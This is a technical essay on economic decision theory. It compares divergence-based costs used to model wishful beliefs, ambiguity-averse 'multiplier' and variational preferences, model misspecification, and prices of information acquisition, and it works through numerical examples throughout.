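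Caplin and Leahy suggest combining data on choices with data on beliefs. Paying people for accurate predictions would not be enough, because a paid prediction is also a choice. For example, two agents might each hold a bet worth 4 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, and be offered a small extra reward for predicting well. The wishful agent reports a probability of 0.959 for the good state. An agent who believes the probability is 0.3 but has the transformed utility also reports 0.959, since it values the reward about 54.6 times as much in the good state as in the bad one. Only reports that don't affect the agents' payoffs could distinguish the two, but people have less reason to answer carefully when their payoffs don't depend on the answer.

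Kovach avoids the problem by supposing that the wish attaches to what a person already owns. In one example, a driver who prefers an electric car inherits shares in an oil company, comes to think that strict environmental rules are less likely, and then prefers a petrol car. Suppose two states are equally likely and an agent owns a bet that pays 1 unit of utility in the first. With the exponential tilt and θ = 1, the agent gives the first state a probability of 0.731. If it can swap the bet for utilities of either (3, 2) or (2, 3) in the two states, it values these options at 2.73 and 2.27 and takes (3, 2). If its bet had paid in the second state instead, it would have taken (2, 3).

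Neither a fixed transformation of utility nor Caplin and Leahy's theory allows this reversal, because in both, the agent gives up the old bet and evaluates only what it will own. Kovach's test can therefore detect a belief that persists after the reason for it has gone, but not one that adjusts instantly to each option the agent considers.

Mayraz proposes comparing bets with known probabilities to bets whose probabilities are a matter of judgement. Caplin and Leahy similarly expect little distortion about a coin that everyone knows is fair. A person who takes risks only when the probabilities are a matter of judgement is then more likely to be wishful than fond of risk. But a liking for unknown odds would produce the same pattern, and Bracha and Brown show that their model can be read as describing such a liking.

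### A price on error or a price on change

Caplin and Leahy use the same divergence as Hyland and Albarracin and multiply it by the same kind of weight, but they measure it from a different belief, q. Their q is what an objective observer believes after seeing all the evidence, so the divergence penalizes the agent for being wrong. Hyland and Albarracin use the agent's own prior belief as q, which penalizes the agent for changing its mind, even when the change is correct.

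The two penalties have opposite effects when θ is large. An agent penalized for error approaches the Bayesian belief, while one penalized for change approaches its prior and stops learning. For the favourable evidence in the table, the Bayesian answer is 0.632. With θ = 5, an agent penalized for error moves from 0.3 to 0.677, while one penalized for change (with α = 1) moves only to 0.409. Calling θ "reluctance to distort a belief" suits only the first agent, because a large θ distorts the second agent's belief by holding it near the prior.

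The difference grows over time if the agent penalized for change adopts each new belief as its next q. Suppose both agents have θ = 1 and start with probability 0.3 on a state they prefer by one unit of utility. The wish first moves both to 0.538. If they then see observations that are equally likely in both states, the agent penalized for error stays there. The other applies its wish again each round, because each move is still worth its penalty, and reaches 0.985 after five rounds in all.

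Caplin and Leahy consider a related version in which the agent incurs a cost for misreading each new signal and then applies Bayes' rule to its own reading. This version can produce polarisation, which they show their main version cannot, and the agent's belief can drift further and further from the truth. The best belief is also no longer guaranteed to be unique, because the agent's expected utility is no longer linear in what it chooses. They suggest that people might misread signals from day to day and occasionally take stock of all the evidence.

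Neither cost measures the harm a false belief does. Caplin and Leahy contrast their approach with those of George Akerlof and William Dickens in 1982 and Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker in 2005, in which the cost of optimism is the bad decisions it causes. For instance, a worker who underestimates a hazard may go without safety equipment. In those theories, an optimistic belief that affects no decision has no cost. A divergence instead assigns the same cost to misjudging the brakes on one's car as to an equal misjudgement about a distant galaxy.

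Removing the agent's stake in which state is true would help to distinguish a penalty for error from a penalty for change. If the agent is penalized for error, its belief then returns from 0.538 to the original 0.3 without any new evidence. If it is penalized for change and has already adopted 0.538 as its reference belief, it has no reason to move back.

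## What does the cost mean for an agent who distrusts its reference belief?

A cautious agent weighs the same two things as a wishful one, with one sign reversed. It has a best guess q about the probabilities, suspects that q is wrong, and wants a plan that still does tolerably well if so. In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed the *multiplier criterion* for such an agent. It values an act, meaning a plan that gives a known utility u in each state, at

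V = min over p of E_p[u] + θ·D(p‖q)

where D is relative entropy. Economists usually call the imagined opponent who picks p Nature. Reversing the sign of u in the exponential tilt gives the opponent's best choice, which multiplies each state's probability by e^(−u/θ) and rescales. The value is then

V = −θ·ln E_q[e^(−u/θ)]

The earlier act is worth 4 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. With q = 0.3 for the good state and θ = 1, the expectation is 0.3·e^(−4) + 0.7, or 0.705, so the act is worth 0.349, while its expected utility is 1.2. The worst-case belief gives the good state a probability of 0.008. With θ = 10, the act is worth 1.041. Its value approaches the expected utility of 1.2 as θ grows, and the worst outcome, 0, as θ shrinks to zero.

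### Distrust or dislike of risk?

Like the wishful agent with a relative entropy cost, the multiplier agent makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser with a transformed utility function. Here that function is −e^(−u/θ), which is more concave than u. Strzalecki (2008) illustrates the resulting problem in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* by comparing two people. One trusts q completely and has utility −e^(−x) for x units of money. The other has utility x and θ = 1. They make the same choices among all bets on the states, although only the second distrusts q. The difference could matter to a government deciding how much to spend on resolving the uncertainty.

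Bets with known odds can tell the two apart. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer the urn with known contents. Suppose a correct guess pays 4, and both people give the colours even odds in the second urn. The person with the concave utility values a bet on either urn the same as a sure 0.675. The other applies the penalty only where the odds are unknown, so values a bet on the first urn at 2 and a bet on the second at 0.675.

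### Which costs fit cautious choices?

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace θ·D(p‖q) with a general cost c(p) and characterise the agents who choose in this way. They let an act pay a lottery with known odds in each state, so that an agent can mix two acts state by state. Five conditions define what they call variational preferences:

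- *Order.* The agent can rank any two acts, ranks them transitively, and isn't indifferent between all of them.
- *Monotonicity.* If one act does at least as well as another in every state, the agent likes it at least as much.
- *Continuity.* A small enough change in the proportions of a mixture doesn't reverse a strict preference.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
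- *Weak certainty independence.* If the agent mixes two acts with the same sure result in the same proportions, its preference between the mixtures doesn't depend on which sure result it used.

Ellsberg's second urn shows why someone might accept the fourth condition. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

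The last condition means that adding the same utility to every state doesn't change any ranking, though changing the proportions of the mixture still can. At θ = 1, the multiplier agent prefers a sure 0.5 to the act worth 0.349. If it gets its choice only with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise, the sure result becomes 0.05 and the act becomes (0.4, 0), which is worth 0.104, so the agent prefers the act.

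A stronger axiom from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory rules out such reversals. Their agent values an act at its lowest expected utility over a fixed set of beliefs, which amounts to a cost of zero for beliefs inside the set and infinity for those outside. As with the all-or-nothing cost for wishful thinking, multiplying the stakes doesn't change the worst-case belief.

An agent satisfies the five conditions exactly when some utility function and some cost c represent its choices, where c is convex, lower semicontinuous, and zero for at least one belief. Lower semicontinuity means the cost of a belief is never above the limit of the costs of beliefs approaching it. The cost need not be strictly convex, and it can be zero for many beliefs.

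We can't infer anything about the agent's psychology from the convexity of c, because replacing a non-convex part of c with a straight line across it wouldn't change any choices. The same is true for wishful agents. Strict convexity does affect behaviour, because it gives each act a single worst-case belief, which makes the act's value change smoothly with its payoffs.

The difference is easy to see in small bets. Suppose a bet pays 1 in the good state. An agent of Gilboa and Schmeidler's kind, whose set contains every probability of that state from 0.2 to 0.4, buys the bet at a price per unit below 0.2, sells it above 0.4, and does neither in between, however small the stake. The multiplier agent with q = 0.3 and θ = 1 would pay 0.210 for the whole bet, 0.0290 for a tenth of it and 0.00299 for a hundredth. As the stake shrinks, its price per unit approaches 0.3, the price it would pay if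 it trusted q, because its cost is zero only at q.

### What choices reveal about the cost

An observer who knows the agent's utility function can recover a cost from the agent's choices. For each belief p, the smallest cost that fits those choices is the largest amount by which any act's value to the agent exceeds its expected utility under p. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, show that this is the only cost that fits if utility is unbounded. If utility is bounded, there is also a largest cost, and every convex, lower semicontinuous function between the two fits the choices equally well.

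The largest and smallest costs consistent with the same choices can be far apart. For an agent who trusts q completely, the largest cost is infinite everywhere except at q. If the agent's utilities range from 0 to 1, the smallest is the total variation distance from q. Shifting probability between states then never lowers expected utility by more than it costs, so the opponent gains nothing by moving away from q. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether an agent trusts q completely or assigns finite costs to other beliefs.

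The cost also orders agents by their aversion to ambiguity, or unknown odds. One agent is more averse than another if, whenever it prefers an act to a sure result, the other does too. If two agents have the same unbounded utility function, the first is more averse exactly when its cost is no higher than the second's at every belief. Among multiplier agents with the same q, the one with the smaller θ is more averse.

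Agents with different divergences often can't be ranked by caution, because each is more cautious than the other about some acts. Suppose q is (0.3, 0.7), and one agent uses relative entropy while the other uses half of chi-squared. Relative entropy is lower for a move to (0.5, 0.5), at 0.087 against 0.095, but higher for a move to (0, 1), at 0.357 against 0.214.

### Chi-squared and the variance

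If the cost is θ times chi-squared, the variance term that a wishful agent adds to an act's mean utility is subtracted instead:

V = E_q[u] − Var_q(u)/(4θ)

which is the mean-variance formula that Harry Markowitz introduced into finance. It holds when the utility in every state is at most 2θ above the mean, since beyond that the opponent's best choice would require a negative probability. In the running example, with θ = 1, the good state is 2.8 above the mean. The formula would give 0.36, but the opponent rules out the good state altogether, and the act is worth 0.429.

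Outside that range, the mean-variance formula can rank a prospect below one that never pays more and sometimes pays less. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with four equally likely states. One prospect pays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another pays 1, 2, 3 and 5. An investor who subtracts the variance from the mean (θ = ¼) values the first at 1.25 and the second at 0.5625, because the extra unit raises the variance more than the mean. The chi-squared agent values both at 1.625. Its worst-case belief is (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) in each case, so the payoffs in the best two states don't affect its valuation.

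In the portfolio example, an investor divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one that pays 1.05 in its best state. As that payoff rises to 3, with everything else unchanged, the mean-variance investor cuts the risky investment from 2.083 times wealth to 0.057. The chi-squared agent reduces it to 1.838 and then stops. The divergence therefore both justifies the mean-variance formula and corrects it where it fails.

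### From the sure-thing principle to relative entropy

Maccheroni and his co-authors wrote that "there might not exist behaviorally significant axioms", meaning conditions on choices, that single out relative entropy. Strzalecki found that three axioms from Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility are enough to do so. The central one is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts give the same results outside an event, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared results are.

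A chi-squared agent violates this. Let three states have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and let θ = 1. Act A pays 2 in the first state and 0 in the second, while act B pays 0.7 in both. If both acts pay 0 in the third state, A is worth 0.313 and B is worth 0.319, so the agent prefers B. If both pay 2 there, A is worth 1.313 and B is worth 1.244, so the agent prefers A. The shared payoff matters because it changes the mean, and variance depends on how far each payoff is from the mean. A multiplier agent with θ = 1 prefers B in both cases.

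Under Savage's other two axioms, the agent's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize, and the states can be divided into arbitrarily unlikely events. With the sure-thing principle, these axioms imply that a variational agent ranks acts by E_q[φ(u)] for some function φ. Weak certainty independence means that adding a constant to u does not change the ranking, so φ must be linear or exponential. Uncertainty aversion makes φ concave, which leaves either −e^(−u/θ) or the linear case, which is plain expected utility. By the closed form, the exponential case is equivalent to a relative entropy penalty, even though none of the axioms involves a distance between beliefs.

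This result is stronger than its counterpart for wishful agents, because it selects relative entropy from all variational costs, not just from the f-divergences. But the sure-thing principle is a demanding condition for people who distrust their probabilities. In another of Ellsberg's problems, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The two pairs of bets differ only in whether yellow wins, so this pattern violates the principle. If the states are the three colours, no multiplier agent can have these preferences. An agent with any other f-divergence and an even q can't have them either, because it treats the colours alike and so can't distinguish red's known probability of a third from the guessed probabilities of a third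 for black and yellow.

### Doubting a whole set of models

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, measure the cost from a set of reference beliefs. Their decision maker has several *structured models*, each with a scientific or economic rationale, such as competing climate models. It doesn't know which is best and suspects that all of them are wrong. They call Q the set of models, and define a *statistical distance* c(p, q) as a function with values from zero to infinity that is lower semicontinuous and is zero exactly when p = q. The cost of a belief is its distance from the nearest model, so an act is worth

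V = min over p of { E_p[u] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

Swapping the two minimisations makes this easy to compute, because we can then work out the act's value under each model separately and take the lowest. In Ellsberg's three-colour problem, suppose Q contains every belief that gives red a probability of 1/3, c is relative entropy with θ = 1, and a win is worth 1. A bet on red is then worth 0.237 and a bet on black 0, because some model in Q gives black a probability of 0. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 0.547 and one on "red or yellow" 0.237. These values match the usual preferences.

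The theory separates doubt about which model in Q is right from the fear that all of them are wrong. As θ grows without limit, that fear disappears, and the agent values an act at its lowest expected utility across the models in Q. If Q also contains only one model, this value is simply the act's expected utility under that model. With one model and a finite θ, the criterion is Hansen and Sargent's.

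Its axioms concern two rankings. The first ranks one act above another only if it is better under every model, so it leaves many pairs of acts unranked. The second describes the agent's actual choices. It matches the first wherever the first ranks a pair, and otherwise favours sure results, which is why the agent judges an act by its lowest value over the models. Dropping this caution allows less extreme rules, such as averaging the values with a prior over Q. Since every model may be false, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret a model's prior probability as the probability that it fits the truth best.

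Here, "divergence" means only a statistical distance that is infinite whenever p gives positive probability to an event that q rules out. Relative entropy qualifies, but reverse relative entropy, Hellinger and squared distance don't. The restriction follows from the axiom that the agent is indifferent between two acts that are almost surely the same under every model. Without it, a cautious agent could fear disasters that have zero probability under all its models, just as the wishful investor believed in an impossible jackpot.

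When the cost is measured from a set of models Q, it is zero at every model in Q, not just at a single belief. For an act with a sure result, every model in Q is therefore a worst-case belief. The cost also may not be convex. If Q contains only (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), their even mixture has a positive cost although both models have zero cost, but the agent's choices can't reveal this lack of convexity.

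### How large should θ be?

The size of θ depends on the units of utility. If we multiply every utility by ten, we must also multiply θ by ten to leave choices unchanged. Strzalecki proposes measuring θ with Ellsberg's two urns. Choices about the known urn reveal the utility function, and the drop in value for the unknown urn reveals θ. For example, if someone with linear utility values a bet that pays 4 or 0 at 2 on the known urn and at 1.8 on the unknown one, their θ is about 10.

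Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent developed a different approach, based on *detection-error probabilities*. An agent has little reason to fear a belief that its data would already have shown to be false. Each θ has a corresponding worst-case belief. If q and this belief are equally likely to have generated a record as long as the agent's own, and we attribute the record to whichever makes it more likely, the detection-error probability is the chance that we attribute it wrongly. An error rate near one half means that the agent can't use its data to distinguish the two beliefs, and a rate near zero means that it is guarding against a belief it should already have ruled out.

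The table does this for the act worth 4 or 0, with q = 0.3 and independent past observations of the state.

| θ | Value of the act | Worst-case probability of the good state | Error rate, 10 observations | Error rate, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.349 | 0.008 | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.749 | 0.102 | 21% | below 1% |
| 10 | 1.041 | 0.223 | 39% | 19% |

Someone who wants an error rate of about 20% would choose a θ of about 3 after 10 observations and about 10 after 100. So under this method θ rises as data accumulate and isn't a fixed trait of the agent. It also has to rise with the stakes, because a larger prize gives the opponent a reason to distort the belief further. The method also needs an acceptable error rate, which statistics doesn't provide. Strzalecki calls the method heuristic and presents measuring θ from choices as a complement to it.

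Giacomo Lanzani lets θ depend on how well the agent's models have fitted so far. *Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) describes the rule. The agent divides the likelihood of its data under the best-fitting distribution of any kind by the likelihood under its best-fitting model. The logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of observations and by a constant k, is 1/θ. With one model and repeated trials, the average log ratio is the relative entropy of the observed frequencies from q. If q is 0.3 and the good state occurs 20 times in 100, this is 0.0257, so k = 0.1 gives a θ of 3.9. If it occurs 30 times, θ is infinite and the agent trusts q. The level of θ still depends on k, even though the data determine how it changes.

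This rule can produce cycles. Fudenberg and Mudekereza describe a central bank that lets its currency float while it trusts its model. A forecasting failure lowers θ, and the bank returns to a fixed exchange rate. The calm that follows restores its trust, and it floats the currency again.

In some problems, the degree of distrust doesn't affect the decision. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) considers an official who must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial only in Pennsylvania. The opponent can choose any prior and any data-generating process within a fixed relative entropy of the official's models. For estimation and for choosing a treatment, the best decision rule in large samples is the one that would be best if the models were correct, whatever that limit is. Both the allowed errors and the losses are symmetric around the reference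 model, and an inefficient estimator would give the opponent more to exploit.

### Is a nearby belief a plausible one?

Relative entropy depends only on how the probabilities change, so two alternatives with the same ratios to the reference belief q have the same cost, even if one has a known mechanism and the other would require a string of coincidences. Fudenberg and Mudekereza object that relative entropy also ignores complexity. They think people fear simple stories of failure more than diffuse ones, so they add μ·H(p) to the opponent's cost, where H(p) = −Σ p·ln p is entropy and μ measures the dislike of complexity.

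In their example, a risky action pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, a safe one pays 7/12 in both of two equally likely states, and θ = 1. Without the new term, the risky action is slightly better, with a value of 0.5843 against 0.5833. With μ = 0.4, the risky action's value is 0.8596 and the safe action's is 0.8606, so the agent chooses the safe one. Both values rise because entropy adds to the total, but the safe action gains more. Its worst-case belief stays at even odds, where entropy is highest, while the opponent can lower the risky action's value by concentrating probability on the bad state. Fudenberg and Mudekereza show that a strong enough preference for simplicity can also end the kind of cycle that affects the central bank.

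With the added term, the total cost is no longer lowest at the reference belief. For q = (0.7, 0.3), it is lowest at about (0.804, 0.196), so the opponent chooses a belief other than q even when the payoff is the same in every state. The total cost is strictly convex only while μ is below θ. Once μ exceeds θ, the opponent puts all the probability on one state. Entropy also depends on how finely the agent describes the states. If the agent splits the bad state into three equally likely versions with the same payoff, the worst-case probability of the good state rises from 0.437 to 0.617. Under relative entropy alone, that probability stays at 0.462.

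The complaint is right about what relative entropy leaves out, but entropy is a poor substitute for plausibility because relabelling an outcome can change the entropy so much. The agent can express judgements of plausibility better through a set of models. It can include the alternatives it has reason to take seriously and use the divergence to cover other beliefs. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe these other beliefs as "statistical artifacts", whose only role is to test how badly a plan could do.

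### Whose reluctance does the cost describe?

For an agent who distrusts its reference belief, the penalty is added to expected utility, whereas for a wishful agent it is subtracted. In the running example, the worst-case belief gives the act an expected utility of only 0.031, and the penalty contributes the other 0.318 of its value. The penalty therefore can't be a mental cost to the agent, since that would make the act worse. Strzalecki describes it as a cost to Nature, but Nature is fictitious. Literally, the agent gives less weight to beliefs further from q, and a large θ means that it trusts q, not that it finds changing its mind difficult.

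The agent also doesn't have to believe p, because the worst case depends on the act under consideration. The opponent lowers the good state's probability to 0.008 for the act worth 4 in that state, and raises it to 0.959 for the opposite act, worth 4 in the bad state. An agent comparing the two acts uses both probabilities at once, while its best guess remains 0.3.

After the agent has chosen, the worst-case belief can still justify the choice. Suppose the agent can buy any amount of a bet that gains 3 units in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. With θ = 1, it buys about 0.063 of the bet, and the worst-case probability of the good state at that amount is exactly 1/4. Someone who believed this probability was 1/4 would think the bet fair and be content with this amount, but also with any other. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* lists such a person's preferences as "ex post Bayesian",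 separately from multiplier preferences.

The distinction matters to anyone measuring beliefs. If nothing depends on the answer, the multiplier agent can honestly report 0.3. But if the agent is paid for its prediction, the report is itself a choice, and an agent that already holds the act worth 4 in the good state does best to report 0.008.

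## How is the price of learning related to the price of a changed belief?

In the theories so far, the divergence affects which belief an agent adopts or which belief it uses to judge a plan. Economists also use divergences to price information. An agent with prior q chooses a signal, such as a medical test, and pays for it before seeing the result. Suppose result r has probability m(r) and leads to the posterior p_r. The price is θ times the average divergence of the posteriors from the prior:

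θ·Σ m(r)·D(p_r‖q)

When the result arrives, the agent updates by Bayes' rule. It has already incurred the cost of learning, so the divergence gives it no reason to stay near q. A large θ makes this agent acquire little information, but doesn't make it resist information it already has. By contrast, a large θ makes Hyland and Albarracin's agent underreact even to evidence it gets at no cost.

A wishful agent can incur the same cost as a buyer of information without learning anything about the state. Suppose a test moves the probability of the first state from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. Each move has a relative entropy of 0.368, so the test costs 0.368θ. A wishful agent who owns a bet worth 2.197θ in the first state also moves from 0.5 to 0.9 at the same cost, but does so whichever state is true. The buyer reaches 0.9 only half the time, and the first state is then true in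 90% of cases.

### The expected fall in uncertainty

When D is relative entropy, the average divergence is the *mutual information* between the signal and the state. The economist Christopher Sims made it the standard price in 2003, in a theory called rational inattention. Mutual information also equals the reduction the agent expects from the signal in the Shannon entropy of its belief, H(q) = −Σ q·ln q, a measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty.

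To derive this, split the logarithm in the relative entropy of one posterior:

D(p_r‖q) = −H(p_r) − Σ p_r·ln q

Now average over the results. A Bayesian's posteriors average to the prior, so the last term becomes −Σ q·ln q, which is H(q):

Σ m(r)·D(p_r‖q) = H(q) − Σ m(r)·H(p_r)

In the example, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), a drop of 0.368.

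The two sides are equal only on average. If a surprising result moves an agent's probability from 0.9 back to 0.5, the relative entropy of the move is 0.511, but the agent's uncertainty rises by 0.368.

The same argument works for any Bregman divergence. The tangent term in its formula, ∇φ(q)·(p_r − q), averages to zero, which leaves the average rise in the convex function φ, or the average fall in −φ. For squared distance, we can measure uncertainty by 1 − Σ q², which is zero at certainty. In the example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.18, a drop of 0.32, which equals the squared distance of each move, 0.4² + 0.4².

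Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, explain what these pairs have in common. They define the value of news that moves an agent's belief from q to p as how much better the agent's new choice of action is than its old one, judged by p. Uncertainty is the payoff the agent expects to lose because it doesn't know the state. If both measures come from the same decision, the average value of news always equals the expected fall in uncertainty, and the value is the Bregman divergence of the uncertainty measure. Conversely, every concave measure of uncertainty that is zero when the state is known comes from some decision. The equality can fail if the measures don't match; for example, average relative entropy doesn't equal the expected fall in 1 − Σ q².

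The simplest decision has a single cutoff. For example, a patient might accept a treatment if the chance of improvement is above 0.5. News that moves this chance from 0.49 to 0.9 is valuable because it changes the decision, but news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing. Frankel and Kamenica show that with two states, every decision problem is equivalent to a collection of such cutoffs. If all cutoffs c are equally common, the value of news is proportional to squared distance. If their frequency is proportional to 1/(c·(1 − c)), the value is relative entropy. Relative entropy therefore suits someone whose decisions often depend on small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1.

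Philosophers disagree about how to interpret mutual information. In *Information and Inaccuracy*, Roche and Shogenji argue that interpreting it as a reduction in uncertainty conflicts with the idea that more information improves one's epistemic position, other things being equal. They also reject justifying it as an average divergence, because the result depends on which divergence one chooses. They propose interpreting it as a reduction in expected inaccuracy. If inaccuracy is measured by the logarithmic penalty, this equals the reduction in uncertainty, because the entropy H(q) is the penalty that an agent with belief q expects to receive.

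### Buying at once or in steps

Frankel and Kamenica warn that their results concern the benefits of information, and that a cost need not have the same properties. But one of those properties is also attractive in a price. Suppose the agent replaces the test above with two weaker ones, taken in turn. The first moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3, with equal chance. From 0.7, the second moves it to 0.9 with probability 0.75 and to 0.1 with probability 0.25. From 0.3, the chances are reversed. The belief again ends at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The table gives the average divergence in each case, rounded to three decimals.

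| Divergence | At once | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.368 | 0.082 | 0.286 | 0.368 |
| Squared distance | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Chi-squared | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.571 | 0.731 |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reverse relative entropy | 0.511 | 0.087 | 0.373 | 0.461 |
| Hellinger (squared) | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.158 | 0.200 |

With the first two divergences, the total is the same. The cost of each step is the expected fall in the same measure of uncertainty, so the uncertainty after the first step cancels out when the costs are added. For relative entropy, the sum is (0.693 − 0.611) + (0.611 − 0.325) = 0.693 − 0.325.

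This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent can bring the total squared distance of a move close to zero by dividing it into small steps, because that agent could move straight to its destination. A Bayesian at 0.7 can't be sure of moving up to 0.9, and the occasional long move down to 0.1 adds back the squared distance that the small steps remove.

According to Frankel and Kamenica, only Bregman divergences keep the total cost of every signal the same however the agent divides it. A smooth measure D is a Bregman divergence if its second derivative with respect to p does not depend on q. This derivative is 1/p for each term of relative entropy, which is a Bregman divergence, and 2/q for chi-squared, which is not. No metric is a Bregman divergence. For example, if a client paid a consultant according to the straight-line distance between the client's old and new beliefs, the consultant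 could earn more by spreading one finding over two reports.

When buying a signal in steps lowers the total price, an agent that can do so has no reason to buy it all at once. For small changes in belief, every smooth f-divergence is close to a multiple of relative entropy, so the total price of buying the signal as a long series of very weak tests approaches that multiple of mutual information. Under reverse relative entropy, dividing the signal this way lowers the price from 0.511 towards 0.368. Under chi-squared, it raises the price from 0.64 towards 0.736, so the agent prefers to buy the signal all at once.

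### Measuring the signal instead of the belief

For a fixed prior, we can replace the divergence with any convex function of the posterior that is never negative and is zero at the prior. Economists call the resulting prices of learning *posterior-separable*. They include the average of any divergence that is convex in the posterior p, such as chi-squared. Only the Bregman divergences use the same measure of uncertainty for every prior.

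Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, generalise this class with a cost they call *f-information*. It depends on how much the probabilities of the results differ between states. Let P_s(r) be the probability of result r in state s, and let g be a benchmark distribution over results. The cost is

min over g of Σ g(r)·f(P_1(r)/g(r), …, P_n(r)/g(r))

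where f is now a convex function of n ratios, one for each state, and is zero when they all equal 1. The best g is a kind of average of the n distributions. Variance has a similar structure, as the lowest average squared distance from a single number, which turns out to be the mean.

In the simplest version, which they call Csiszár information, the cost is the prior-weighted average of an ordinary f-divergence between each P_s and the benchmark g. If g is m, the overall distribution of results, this equals the average f-divergence of the posteriors from the prior, because Bayes' rule makes P_s(r)/m(r) equal to p_r(s)/q(s). Under relative entropy, m always gives the lowest cost, which is mutual information. Under other divergences, a different benchmark can give a lower cost. Suppose two states are equally likely and a test is positive with probability 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second.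 Under m, a positive result has probability 0.3, and the average chi-squared divergence of the posteriors from the prior is 0.190. A benchmark that gives positive results a probability of 0.331 lowers the cost to 0.185.

To find out what the agent buys, we can treat each result as a recommendation to take some action a. Let u(a, s) be the utility of that action in state s, and let f include the price per unit. Under Csiszár information, the best signal satisfies

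P_s(a) = g(a)·f*′(u(a, s) − λ(s))

where f* is the convex conjugate of f and λ(s) makes the probabilities in state s add up to one. In the general case, the slope of f* becomes a partial derivative that can depend on the action's utility in every state. The benchmark must be optimal too, which under Csiszár information means that Σ q(s)·f*(u(a, s) − λ(s)) is the same for every action the agent uses and no higher for any other.

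The first condition has the same form as Burgh and Melo's solution for a wishful agent, but here the agent tilts the probabilities of its actions in each state, not its belief about the states. With relative entropy, the slope is exponential, so an action's probability in a state is proportional to g(a)·e^(u/θ). An agent that earns 2.197θ for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states is true guesses correctly 90% of the time. It would choose the test that moves its belief to 0.9 or 0.1.

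With Csiszár information, the agent may choose a signal that is sometimes inconclusive, which mutual information almost never predicts. Suppose a correct guess about two equally likely states is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the agent can take a safe payment instead. With mutual information and θ = 1, the agent always buys a signal and guesses if the payment is below 0.620, and takes the payment without learning anything if it is above. It can mix the two only when they are equally good. Mixing gains nothing because a signal that is inconclusive half the time costs half as much as one that never is.

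Let f(t) be (t − 1)²/2, which has the same curvature at 1. Always guessing is worth 0.625 after the cost of the signal. If the safe payment is also 0.625, the agent does better with a signal that is inconclusive 53% of the time, which is worth 0.627. The agent takes the payment after an inconclusive result, and its other guesses are right 77% of the time instead of 75%. Inconclusive signals are best for any payment between 0.618 and 0.634. With mutual information, this narrow range shrinks to a point, as Bloedel and colleagues prove it does with every posterior-separable cost that treats the states alike. They also note that inconclusive results are common in medical testing.

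### Should the price depend on the prior?

Under mutual information, a laboratory test that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease, costs 0.368 if the patient's prior is 0.5. It costs only 0.017 if the prior is 0.01, because the patient expects the result to change their belief very little. The laboratory does the same work in both cases, so it has no reason to charge the second patient about a twentieth as much. Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, accordingly treat prior-dependent and prior-independent costs separately.

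Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, accept that mutual information may suit the effort of reading a newspaper, which is what Sims wanted to model. They want a price for producing the newspaper. Their axioms never mention a prior:

- Two signals that are equally informative cost the same.
- The cost of two signals together is the sum of their separate costs, if their results are independent given the state.
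- A signal that works with probability ½, and otherwise reveals nothing, costs half as much, and likewise for other probabilities.
- The cost changes continuously with the signal.

They prove that the cost must then be a weighted sum of relative entropies between the distributions of results in different states:

Σ β_ij·D(P_i‖P_j)

The weight β_ij measures how hard it is to rule out state j when state i is the true one. For the laboratory test, D(P₁‖P₂) and D(P₂‖P₁) are both 1.758, so the test costs (β₁₂ + β₂₁)·1.758 for every patient.

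Repeating the test doubles this cost. Under mutual information, for a patient who starts at 0.5, the first test costs 0.368 and an independent repeat costs only 0.146 on average, because the first has already removed much of the uncertainty. Even with unlimited repeats, the total cost would not exceed 0.693. Pomatto and colleagues give the example of a coin that favours either heads or tails by 80 to 20. Under mutual information, infinitely many tosses cost only about 3.6 times as much as one. Under their own cost, certainty has an infinite cost, as it does in Caraffa's theory, but each observation adds the same amount, whereas in Caraffa's theory each doubling of the data does.

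The weights can also reflect which states resemble each other. If the states are numbers, Pomatto and colleagues suggest making β_ij inversely proportional to (i − j)², so that nearby numbers are harder to tell apart. In their example, a country's GDP per head could be any whole number from 20,000 to 80,000. Learning whether it is even then costs more than 6,000 times as much as learning, with the same accuracy, whether it is above 50,000. Under mutual information and a uniform prior, the two cost practically the same. Equal costs are reasonable for someone reading a published figure, whose last digit is as easy to read as its first, but not for the statisticians who have to measure GDP.

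With a fixed prior, we can still write this cost as an expected change in a function of the agent's belief,

F(p) = Σ β_ij·(p_i/q_i)·ln(p_i/p_j)

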